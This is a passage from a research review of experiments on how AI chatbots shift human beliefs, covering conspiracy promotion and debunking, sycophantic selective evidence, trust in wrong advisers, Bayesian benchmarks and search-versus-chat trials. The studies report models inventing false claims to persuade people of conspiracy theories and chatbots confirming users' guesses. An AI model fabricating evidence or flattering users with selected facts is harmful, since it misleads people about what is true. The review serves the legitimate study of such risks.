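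In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75%. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

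Starting with uncertain people makes the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, but the results may not apply to either of those groups. The last column of the table gives the share of checkable claims supporting the theory that were rated false by an automated fact-checker.

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
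|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The true side had no consistent advantage when models could lie, even though 91% of the theories were false according to the same kind of fact-check. GPT-4o with its standard safeguards argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Of the last three models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims but raised belief the most, so lying more did not obviously help.

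Arguing against a theory did produce more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The two directions also had different effects on what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would post in favour of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the models argued against it, but none of the models significantly increased that share when they argued for it.

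The researchers did not include a control arm with an unrelated chat, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief after one. They can therefore be confident about the gap between the two arms, which was nearly 26 points in the first experiment, but less confident about how much of it came from each arm. If belief would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as it did after the unrelated chat in *Just the Facts*, then the assistant raised belief by 15.0 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 10.7 when it argued against it. The drift was probably smaller here, because people started near the middle of the scale and so had less reason to move in one direction.

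**Telling the model to use only accurate information.** In the third experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief about as much as before, but it raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9. The researchers tested this instruction on a separate sample, which was about 11 years younger on average, instead of randomly assigning participants to the old or new instructions. They also didn't preregister the experiment. But the drop is large and limited to raising belief, so a difference between the samples is unlikely to explain it.

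The instruction reduced GPT-4o's effect in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the others, GPT-4o did promote the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of its earlier effect. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 of the roughly 7 points lost, and the failure to promote the theory accounts for about 3. Costello and colleagues attribute the loss largely to that failure, which seems to understate how much less persuasive the accurate arguments were. The split is approximate, because GPT-4o may have been more likely to defend theories that had some real evidence behind them.

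Accurate claims could still mislead, because a model can pick the suspicious details of an event and leave out the context that explains them. In the first two experiments, belief rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, only slightly less than the average increase.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently without any instruction to be truthful. It argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and usually argued against it. Belief fell by 14.0 points in an arm that was meant to raise it.

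The harm was also reversible, at least in the short term. After the model had promoted a theory, a second model corrected the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. People rated their belief immediately afterwards, so the result doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

### Detail, confidence and a record of being wrong

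Researchers can also tell a model how to present its answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* varied how detailed and how confident the answers were. The study is a borderline case because a model generated the answers in advance, but it defined each condition by a checklist instead of a single text. A detailed answer had to contain at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. A hesitant answer included phrases such as "I'm not sure", a confident one used words such as "undoubtedly", and a neutral one had neither.

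The 304 participants each judged 24 statements, half factual and half matters of opinion, before and after reading an AI answer. The researchers prepared 2,160 answers for 240 statements, so their results depend far less on a few texts than the raw milk experiment's results do. Detailed answers moved people further towards the AI's position. Beliefs moved an average of 10.6 points after hesitant answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after confident ones.

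The paper concludes that moderate confidence persuades best, but its tests compare neutral and confident answers only with hesitant ones. They show that hedging reduces an answer's influence but don't establish that a neutral tone persuades better than a confident one. "Detail" also combines sources, facts and statistics, so its advantage could come from any of them.

People also learn from experience whether an assistant is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled that experience in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants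 learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The first three experiments included advisers that were always right or always wrong. The table shows how many people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
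| Second, conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third, conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third, conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Third, bare hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Third, bare hint | No | 19% | 16% |

When people weren't told the correct answers, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The percentages in the first two experiments are very high partly because the fifth question was one the participant had felt unsure about. The third experiment was a tougher test because the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. It also randomly assigned who learned the answers. Among participants who knew the adviser had been right four times, it still talked 67% out of the correct answer. Feedback therefore protects people from an adviser that is always wrong, but it can make them more vulnerable to one that is usually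 right.

The bare hint named one answer as correct without giving reasons. It persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversation. Conversation also seems to have helped people tell whether the model was right. During the first four questions of the third experiment, when the model argued against their view, people without feedback accepted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. Yet people who had resisted false answers didn't become more wary of the model later.

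In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with advisers who were ordinary participants. GPT-5 succeeded in 83% of all conversations and the human advisers in 65%. Having a perfect record rather than a half-right one raised GPT-5's success on the last question from 55% to 90%, but barely raised the human advisers' success. However, GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, so the experiment didn't compare equally detailed advice.

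### When every participant reads a different text

In nearly all of these experiments, two people in the same arm read different words. The researchers randomly assigned an instruction, and the model turned it into a new text for each person. Let Tᵢ(1) and Tᵢ(0) be the texts that person i would get under two instructions, and Yᵢ(t) the belief that this person would report after reading text t. The experiment estimates the average of

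Yᵢ(Tᵢ(1)) − Yᵢ(Tᵢ(0)).

With a live assistant, T depends on the model, chance and what the participant types. The estimate is still causal, but it is the effect of giving that instruction to that model.

A different model may produce a different result from the same instruction, as GPT-5.2 did when it was told to promote conspiracy theories. Exact replication may not be possible for long. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by the time Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment, so they switched to GPT-5. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data with it.

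Transcripts let other researchers see what people read. Jones and colleagues released all of their conversations without identifying details, and anyone can browse those from the first experiment on promoting conspiracy theories. The published instructions are useful too. Those for the Trump experiment contain odd shorthand such as "EpistemicToothbrush". The researchers never tested this shorthand, and they dropped it from the Kirk experiment.

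A transcript can't show which words changed someone's mind. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell about 5 points more when the model's first message scored one standard deviation higher on evidence and reasoning. But if a theory is easy to refute, the model may offer more evidence against it and people may also give it up more easily. The randomly assigned instruction to avoid facts provides better evidence of whether facts change minds, even though it changed several things at once.

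Researchers also need to check whether the model followed its instructions. In the conspiracy experiments, an automated judge decided whether the model tried to persuade in the assigned direction in each conversation. It agreed with human coders 84% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. However, it looked only at the model's first substantive reply, so it would miss a model that changed its position later, as happened in Jones and colleagues' experiments. They dropped six questions from their fourth experiment because the model had given in to participants most often on those. Dropping them makes the treatment more consistent, but it probably also removes some of the false answers that are hardest to defend, which could make the model look more persuasive than it would on the full set.

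Removing conversations in which the model disobeyed is risky for the same reason. When told to be accurate, GPT-4o sometimes refused to promote a theory but almost always agreed to argue against one. Dropping the refusals would leave only the theories it was willing to promote in one arm and nearly all theories in the other. Costello and colleagues therefore also estimated whether the model would have followed the opposite instruction, and compared only conversations in which it would have argued either side. Here, arguing against a theory had an effect about 3 points larger than arguing for it (p = 0.045). The result in the table includes every conversation, so it does not depend on that estimate.

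Fact-checking can show whether an instruction to be accurate changed what the model claimed. Across the first three experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, a language model with web access rated 95,707 claims, too many to check by hand. This fact-checker can make mistakes, and checking claims one at a time doesn't detect misleading arguments made from true statements.

Finally, readers may misunderstand a text even when it does what the researcher intended. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* asked people which side each answer took, and they got it wrong 9.8% of the time. Those who misread an answer moved away from its actual position in 75% of cases, compared with 13% for everyone else. Without this question, much of the movement away from the answers' positions would have looked like resistance to the AI.

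Researchers could show each of several saved conversations from the same arm to many new participants, then measure how much the effect varies between conversations that came from the same instruction. The effects would probably be smaller than in the original conversations, because the new participants would not get replies to their own reasons.

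## Experiments in which the correct belief can be calculated

The AI summaries about raw milk and fluoride moved attitudes by up to 0.4 points on a six-point scale. That figure doesn't show whether readers moved too far or not far enough, because nobody had worked out how far the evidence should have moved them. A reader's belief can rise from 50% to 70% because they learned something or because they were misled.

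Jones and colleagues knew the correct answer, so they could count how often consistently wrong advisers led people to a wrong one. To calculate how confident a person should be, researchers also have to fix how informative each piece of evidence is, because someone with weak evidence for a true claim shouldn't be certain of it.

### Bayes' rule and an assistant that leaves things out

Bayes' rule gives the belief that a person should hold after seeing new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

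odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at 50%, which is odds of 1. There are six independent reports, each with a 70% chance of being right. A favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3, and an unfavourable one has a ratio of 3/7. If four reports are for the claim and two against, the odds become

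1 × (7/3)⁴ × (3/7)² ≈ 5.44,

and the correct belief is 5.44 / 6.44, or about 84%.

Now suppose an assistant reads all six reports but passes on only three of the favourable ones. A reader who treats them as a fair sample gets odds of (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, or a belief of about 93%. The distortion is about 8 percentage points (92.7 minus 84.5), even though every report the reader saw was genuine.

Now suppose the reader knows that the assistant always passes on exactly three favourable reports if it can find them. Six reports will include at least three favourable ones 93% of the time if the claim is true, and 26% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 3.6, so the reader should be 78% confident in the claim. The omission therefore lowers even a perfect reasoner's justified confidence by about 6 points, and a trusting reader ends up 14 points above what the three reports support.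 Researchers need to decide beforehand whether to judge the assistant and reader together, against the 84% benchmark, or the reader alone, against the 78% benchmark.

More conversation doesn't necessarily correct the error. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who reasons perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial. In one version, the chatbot stated only true facts but chose those that best supported the opinion the user had just voiced. Some simulated users still became at least 99% confident of something false within 100 rounds. Warning them that the chatbot might be flattering them made this rarer but didn't prevent it. The simulation shows that good reasoning isn't a complete defence against selected facts, but it can't show how often real people are misled this way.

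### Whether people allow for what they haven't seen

The closest human test of this example involved no AI. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), Benjamin Enke had a computer draw six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and paid participants for estimating their average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only when needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before they started.

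For example, someone might see 130, guess "above", and then see 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 125. But the two missing numbers must both be below 100, so they are 70 on average, and the best estimate is (500 + 140) / 6, or about 107. A control group got the same information without having to infer anything, because the computer displayed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number. Both groups should have given the same estimates, and any difference came from neglecting the missing numbers.

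The difference was large, and people tended to fall into two groups rather than all making a moderate error. For 60% of participants, the typical response matched either the Bayesian answer or the plain average of the visible numbers. An on-screen reminder to consider the numbers they couldn't see cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people could make the correction but hadn't thought of it. Harder arithmetic made the neglect worse, even when inferring the missing numbers was no harder.

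People also neglect selection when another person chooses the evidence. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), informed senders chose which pieces of verifiable evidence to show a receiver. Farina and colleagues report in the 2024 version that some receivers partly ignored this selection.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a live chatbot in a task of this kind. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 gave them further examples, chosen according to its instructions.

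| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot given no instruction about how to choose examples had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Almost everyone who used the uninstructed chatbot was wrong, and on average they became more confident. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating with the random list (16.1%) than with the confirming chatbot (1.8%), but the 62-point gap between the random list and the uninstructed chatbot is too wide to be due to dropouts.

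Batista and Griffiths also give a proof of why such examples teach nothing. If a person picks a guess h in proportion to how much they believe it, and the chatbot generates an example d that fits the guess, then d is exactly the kind of example the person already expected. Averaged over guesses and examples,

E[p(h | d)] = p(h),

so people as a group are no closer to the truth than before. But each individual keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess, and grows surer of it. Their experiment has a known answer but still lacks a calculated belief, since that would require a starting probability for every rule a participant might think of. It can show that a rise in confidence was unwarranted, but not by how much.

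### Advice of unknown quality

People using an AI tool seldom know how often it is right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied how people use an AI's advice in that situation (DGP stands for data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the evidence). Each of the 377 US participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and reported how likely each person was to be over 21. For each photograph, an "AI Assistant" then classified the person as more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their answer. About half knew nothing about the assistant. The others learned how often it was right overall (about 76% of the time) and for each age group.

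Across 60,252 pairs of answers, beliefs moved an average of 7.0 percentage points towards the recommendation. The true ages show that this was mostly learning, since the share of answers on the right side of 50% rose from 61.8% to 66.2%. But the assistant alone was right 76.3% of the time, so most people would have done better by adopting its view.

Compared with Bayes' rule, people seem to have changed their beliefs too little in some cases and too much in others. The assistant answered "over 21" for 82.5% of the faces that were over 21 and 30% of those that weren't, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. That answer should therefore move someone from 45% to about 69%, a rise of 24 points, but people who started between 40% and 50% moved only about 8 points. Someone at 2.5% should rise to about 7%, but people who started at 10% or below, with an average of 2.5%, rose to 31.8%.

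This calculation assumes that, among faces in the same age group, the assistant's errors are unrelated to the participant's. That is doubtful because both judged the same photograph, and both may misjudge a teenager who looks 30. Kovach and colleagues point out that without an assumption of this kind there is no single Bayesian answer. Bayes' rule also uses the participant's first answer as the starting point, even if that answer was overconfident. Since participants were right about only 62% of the faces, many who reported 2.5% probably were overconfident, and a jump of 29 points may have brought them closer to the truth.

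Telling people how accurate the assistant was made little difference. Those who had read the 76% figure later estimated its accuracy at 68.2%, compared with 67.0% among those who had not, and the two groups revised their beliefs similarly.

### No change and small changes

The average change of 7 points in the face experiment describes hardly anyone's behaviour. People left their answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases, so in the other 21.4% they must have moved it by about 33 points on average (7.0 / 0.214).

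The same pattern turned up in data that researchers had first read as evidence of general caution. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a scripted AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten rounds of each. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task. After every round, participants found out whether it had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. The Bayesian benchmark was

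p = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f),

where p₀ is the starting belief, c and f are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers so far, and S is the number of past observations that the starting belief is worth. With p₀ = 70% and S = 10, one failure should lower the belief to 7 / 11, or 63.6%, and one success should raise it to 8 / 11, or 72.7%. On average, people moved about half as far as the benchmark.

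In August 2026, the same researchers reanalysed these 7,200 rounds in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the changes were exactly zero. The slope relating people's changes to the Bayesian ones, where 1 would be full agreement, was 0.494 overall but 0.949 among reports that changed (95% confidence interval 0.831 to 1.081). The overall slope therefore combined many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed by about the Bayesian amount.

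This doesn't prove that the people who moved were good Bayesians, because selecting only the reports that changed removes the smallest responses and pushes the slope up. An unchanged report doesn't prove that a belief was fixed either. The person may have changed their mind slightly without bothering to move the slider, or may think in round numbers. In the example above, a success justifies a rise of only 2.7 points, so leaving the slider at 70% is a minor error. Biswas and colleagues found that reports were more likely to change when the feedback was further from what the person had believed, which fits this explanation but also fits real inertia.

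Persuasion experiments should report how many people changed their beliefs, as well as the average change. A chatbot that shifts everyone by 5 points and one that shifts a tenth of its users by 50 have the same average effect, but the second is much more worrying if the claim is false. Experiments that cover several topics have another problem, because people carry their opinion of the AI from one topic to the next. In the original study, people whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, on average.

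### Paying for accurate beliefs

Someone who earns the same fee for any answer can claim to be 90% sure of something just to support their political side or please the researcher. Paying for accuracy gives them a financial reason not to, but only some payment formulas reward honesty. Suppose a researcher deducts money in proportion to the distance between the report and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A person who thinks a claim is 84% likely to be true can then expect to earn the most by reporting 100%.

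A proper scoring rule is one under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The most common is the Brier score, (r − o)², where r is the reported probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If the claim is true, a report of 84% scores (0.84 − 1)² = 0.0256. For someone whose real belief is p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

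which is lowest when r equals p. If 84% is the correct belief, the misled reader who reports 93% expects to score 0.0081 worse, which is (0.93 − 0.84)².

Kovach and colleagues used a variant in which a better score on one randomly chosen answer raised the chance of winning a fixed $6 bonus. Because the prize is fixed, cautious people have no reason to move their answers towards 50%. The researchers told participants that honest reports would give them the best chance of winning, but withheld the formula until the end because an earlier study had found that explaining it in detail can make reports less truthful.

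Payment encourages people to report what they believe, but it doesn't improve their beliefs. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) notes that scoring rules have failed to improve calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. In its experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then worked without it for a bonus based on their Brier scores. During practice, one group saw the AI's original, rather cautious probabilities, another saw more confident ones that matched its real accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts.

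Calibration error fell by about a third in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and stayed about the same in the other two. All three groups improved by similar amounts at telling cancerous cells from the others. So compared with the other displays, the cautious one mainly taught people to be less certain. A Brier score alone would not have distinguished these two kinds of improvement, so researchers should report them separately.

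### Testing people after the tool is gone

An assistant may give people a correct belief today without helping them judge the next claim they meet. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes two measures to keep these apart. The Epistemic Transfer Effect (ETE) compares people who practised checking claims in different ways, and tests them later on new claims without the AI:

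ETE(c, k) = E[Y_later(c) − Y_later(k)].

Here Y is accuracy, c is practice with the AI, and k is the alternative, such as practice without AI or an unrelated activity. Tool-Removal Cost (TRC) is about the present. After people have practised with the AI, chance decides whether they have it for the next claims:

TRC(c) = E[Y_now(c, with AI) − Y_now(c, without AI)].

TRC is a misleading name, as Trattner more or less admits. A high TRC means the tool is useful now, but doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill or become dependent on it.

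In Trattner's hypothetical example, having the AI available raises accuracy by 20 points immediately after practice. Later accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice without it, and 60% after no practice, so the ETE is 0 compared with practice without AI and +10 compared with no practice. People learned something from the AI, but no more than they would have learned by checking claims themselves. An experiment with only one of these comparison groups would show only one of the two results.

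Nobody has yet tested the two measures together as Trattner proposes. The paper's illustrative study randomly assigned 552 US adults to an AI that gave its answer first, an AI that gave the evidence first, or practice with sources, and 474 returned after about eight days. In the immediate test, the AI groups had help with the first four claims but not the last four. Accuracy fell by 19.4 points in the answer-first group and 27.7 in the evidence-first group, but tiredness could explain some of the drop, so neither figure is a true TRC. The later comparison between the two AI versions was inconclusive, and the study had no group without practice.

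Experiments on other kinds of task give mixed results. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), help from an AI improved people's play in a game but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it (d = 0.08). *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that less educated participants kept some of their gains on questions they answered right after losing the assistant. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which conversations with an AI improved people's judgments of misinformation at the time, but their unaided accuracy did not detectably improve over the sessions.

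These tests measure something different from the follow-ups in the conspiracy experiments. If a person's belief in a particular theory is still lower two months after a debunking conversation, the correction has lasted. To find out whether the person has also become better at judging other theories, researchers need to test the person on claims the conversation didn't cover.

### When the evidence itself is in dispute

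The calculation of 84% assumed that each report was right 70% of the time and that the reports were independent. People disagree about both assumptions when the documents are real ones about fluoride or immigration. If the reports are right only 60% of the time, the correct belief is 69%, and if they are right 90% of the time, it is 99%. If three of the four favourable reports repeat one press release, those three count as one report, the evidence is evenly split, and the correct belief is 50%. Two careful readers could therefore reach very different conclusions from the same six documents. Evidence alone also cannot settle how much someone should favour a policy, since that depends partly on what they value.

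Researchers who invent a topic, such as a fictional drug or town, can write the reports about it, decide how often each source is right, and know the correct belief exactly. Some build whole artificial webs. However, participants have no prior knowledge of an invented topic and no stake in it, so their beliefs may be easier to change than beliefs about a real one. In the ranking experiments, opinions moved much further when the candidates were obscure.

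Questions that resolve later, such as whether gas prices will rise by a certain date, let researchers use real topics and still pay for accuracy. But a single outcome is weak evidence of who reasoned well. If the right forecast is 84%, then 84% of the time the event will happen and the misled reader who forecast 93% will get a better Brier score than the reader who forecast 84%. The reader who forecast 84% does better on average, but with these numbers the expected difference would reach twice its standard error only after more than 250 independent questions.

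**Expert panels.** For claims whose truth won't be known soon, Trattner recommends a documented reference judgment based on high-quality evidence, with a record of where the judges disagreed. A range reflects that disagreement better than a single number. If experts put the probability of a claim between 60% and 80%, a reader who moves from 50% to 65% ends up with a defensible belief, while one who moves to 93% ends up more confident than any of the experts. This method works poorly when participants disagree with the experts themselves. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* studies a laboratory version of such disputes, in which participants see competing accounts of how the evidence arose and earn money for accurate beliefs.

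Researchers can also measure distortion without knowing the correct belief, by adapting Enke's control group. They would randomly assign some people to read all six documents and others to read only what the assistant passes on. If the second group ends up 8 points higher, the assistant's selection and presentation raised their beliefs by 8 points, however strong the evidence in the documents is. The full-set group isn't a perfect standard, because people may not read all six documents with equal care. If the documents were slanted to begin with, both groups could be equally wrong.

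## Comparisons of live search engines and chatbots

Some experiments control only which tool a person uses. One group gets an ordinary search engine, another gets a commercial chatbot, and both can ask anything and read whatever comes back. This keeps much of what a closed corpus removes, including the size of the web, the companies' own safeguards and people's freedom to rephrase a question, so the results apply to products people really use. But the tools differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to explain why the groups' results differ or why they don't.

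### Political knowledge in Britain

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomized trials that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran with 2,858 people. Of these, 1,147 took part in the comparison of chat with search, which randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Before and after, they rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics. The two topics a person didn't research serve as a control for how much ratings change when someone simply sees the statements again.

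Researching a topic helped people tell true statements about it from false ones. The gap between their agreement with true statements and with false ones was 0.26 wider for topics they had researched than for topics they hadn't, on the log-odds scale of the statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). This gain was 0.02 larger with chatbots than with search (interval −0.09 to 0.13), which is no clear difference.

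Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the tools did equally well, but their test doesn't establish this. They decided beforehand to treat any difference within ±0.05 as negligible. To show equivalence, the whole interval for the difference would have to fall within that range. Theirs is about twice as wide as the range and extends beyond it at both ends, which they mistakenly treat as evidence of no difference. The true difference could be anything from about a third of the average gain (0.26) in favour of search to about half of it in favour of chat. The best guess is still that the two were similar.

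Some of the statements are also poor tests of knowledge. One scored as true is that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy, which is roughly right for electricity but not for energy as a whole. Another, scored as false, is that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, but some scientists have claimed this. Someone who researched these points carefully could lose marks with either tool, which would make a real difference between the tools harder to detect.

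The other 1,711 people all used GPT-4o, either with its default prompt or with instructions to flatter or persuade. Luettgau and colleagues again found no detectable difference in knowledge (0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). This is weak evidence that such prompts fail to persuade, so it doesn't clearly contradict the experiments with instructed assistants, where instructions mattered a great deal. The side the persuasive model argued was chosen at random, and the analysis described in the paper doesn't take the side into account. If the model moved half of its users one way and half the other, the two shifts would largely cancel out. The researchers also told the persuasive model to use only accurate information.

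### New arguments about familiar debates

*Search or Chat?*, by Yu and colleagues, measured what people could write about a topic. Its 194 participants each researched one of four propositions, such as that bottled water should be banned or that school uniforms should be mandatory. Before and after their research, they listed arguments for and against the proposition and explained their own position. The search page used results from Brave, a live search engine, and the chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini.

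People listed an average of 2.58 new arguments after searching and 2.77 after chatting. Their explanations scored 2.85 and 2.82 out of 4 for reasoning. Neither difference was significant, and about two-thirds of each group reported no change in attitude. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in new arguments from about 0.4 fewer with chat to 0.8 more. The target sample was 202 people, which would give a good chance of detecting a moderate effect (d of about 0.5) but not a small one.

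Yu and colleagues originally planned to subtract the number of arguments people listed beforehand from the number they listed afterwards. Most people didn't repeat their first arguments, so the difference would have meant little, and the researchers counted only new arguments instead. That was sensible, but the count also depends on how much effort people put into the second list.

The researchers looked through the logs and judged that both tools had covered the topics well. This is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how accurate or balanced the material was.

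### Shallower advice from AI summaries

In Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, people who had learned from a language model reported shallower knowledge than people who had used web search. Participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned. In one experiment, 1,501 raters who didn't know where the advice came from found the language model users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). They were also less willing to follow it.

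People still gained shallower knowledge from the AI format when both groups got the same facts, so worse information from the chatbot can't be the whole explanation. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more when they have to find and combine sources themselves.

Adding links to ChatGPT's answers didn't solve the problem. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, in Science News Explores, reports that only about one in four people clicked a link in that experiment, which had about 800 participants. People also rarely opened the chatbots' sources in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues and by He and Liu.

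In PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, "shallower" refers to how much people felt they had learned and how good their advice was. Someone can write thin advice and still have accurate beliefs. The article also notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People who need to act on what they learn might read an AI summary more carefully, or check it.

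### The narrow search effect

Leung and Urminsky went further in replacing live tools with controlled ones. In 21 studies with 9,906 people in total, they examined what they call the narrow search effect, in which people use search terms that lean towards what they already believe, get results that match those terms, and so change their beliefs less than they would after a broader search.

Only a minority of searches are narrow in this sense. Depending on the topic, raters judged between 9% and 34% of participants' search terms to lean in one direction. Of 73 popular Google searches about caffeine, 26% leaned in one direction. Signs of the pattern also appear outside the laboratory. In the weeks after the 2020 US election, people in states with a higher Republican vote share were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for the Biden equivalents (r = 0.53). The correlation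 is across states, so it can't show what any individual believed before searching.

In the study closest to ordinary use, 751 people searched live Google for caffeine's health effects, using either their own term or a broad term shared by everyone in that group. Leung and Urminsky report that broad searching significantly weakened the link between prior and later beliefs (p = 0.029). But the two reported slopes, 0.64 and 0.55, differ by 0.09, and their standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.17. The reported test may have included other variables.

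Whichever figure is right, narrow searching explains little of why beliefs about caffeine persisted. The path from prior belief to later belief through the direction of the search term accounts for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%.

**Custom search engines.** The researchers used a custom search page to vary the results people saw independently of their search terms, which they couldn't do with live Google. In one study, 333 people entered their own query about caffeine and were randomly assigned to see Google's results for that query, for caffeine's risks, for its benefits, or for both. Because everyone had chosen their query in the same way, the differences in belief came from the results.

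People's beliefs about caffeine were most favourable after they saw results about its benefits, less favourable after broad results, and least favourable after results about its risks or results for their own queries. Ordinary search results about caffeine therefore seem to lean negative, and an analysis of Google's results for popular caffeine searches found the same.

In another study, with 193 people, one group saw results for their own query alternated with results for the broad query. Their average belief afterwards was 4.72, compared with 4.22 among people who saw only the results for their own query (p = 0.036). Broader material also raised average ratings in the search and chatbot experiments on age and mental ability. Participants rated broad and narrow material as about equally useful and relevant, so a company might be able to broaden its results without annoying its users.

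Leung and Urminsky describe these findings as broader information promoting belief updating. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that search results influence beliefs, because the studies with custom tools measured beliefs only after the search. If ordinary results lean negative, a balanced page may raise everyone's ratings, even those of people who were already favourable, so two people who disagreed at the start could disagree just as much at the end. The study on live Google measured beliefs both before and after the search, and the benefit of broadening was small.

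Getting people to correct for their own narrow searches had mixed results. Among 130 people, those who searched twice ended with beliefs at least as closely tied to their earlier ones as those who searched once, though the sample was too small to rule out a benefit. Another study assigned 431 people to search for either caffeine's benefits or its risks, and the two groups' beliefs ended 1.67 points apart. When people first had to consider how the opposite search might have changed their view, the gap was 0.87 points, a large reduction for a single question, though about half of the effect remained.

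### Which results conflict

| Study | What it compared | Topics | Outcome | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral with web search | Four UK political issues | Agreement with true and false statements | 1,147 | No detectable difference |
| *Search or Chat?* | GPT-5 mini with Brave results | Four familiar debates | New arguments and reasoning | 194 | No detectable difference |
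| Melumad and Yun | AI summaries with web links | Topics for practical advice | Depth of knowledge and quality of advice | 10,462 in seven experiments | Shallower with AI |
| Leung and Urminsky | Narrow with broad or opposing results | Caffeine, energy, prices, ageing and others | Beliefs | 9,906 in 21 studies | Beliefs follow the results |

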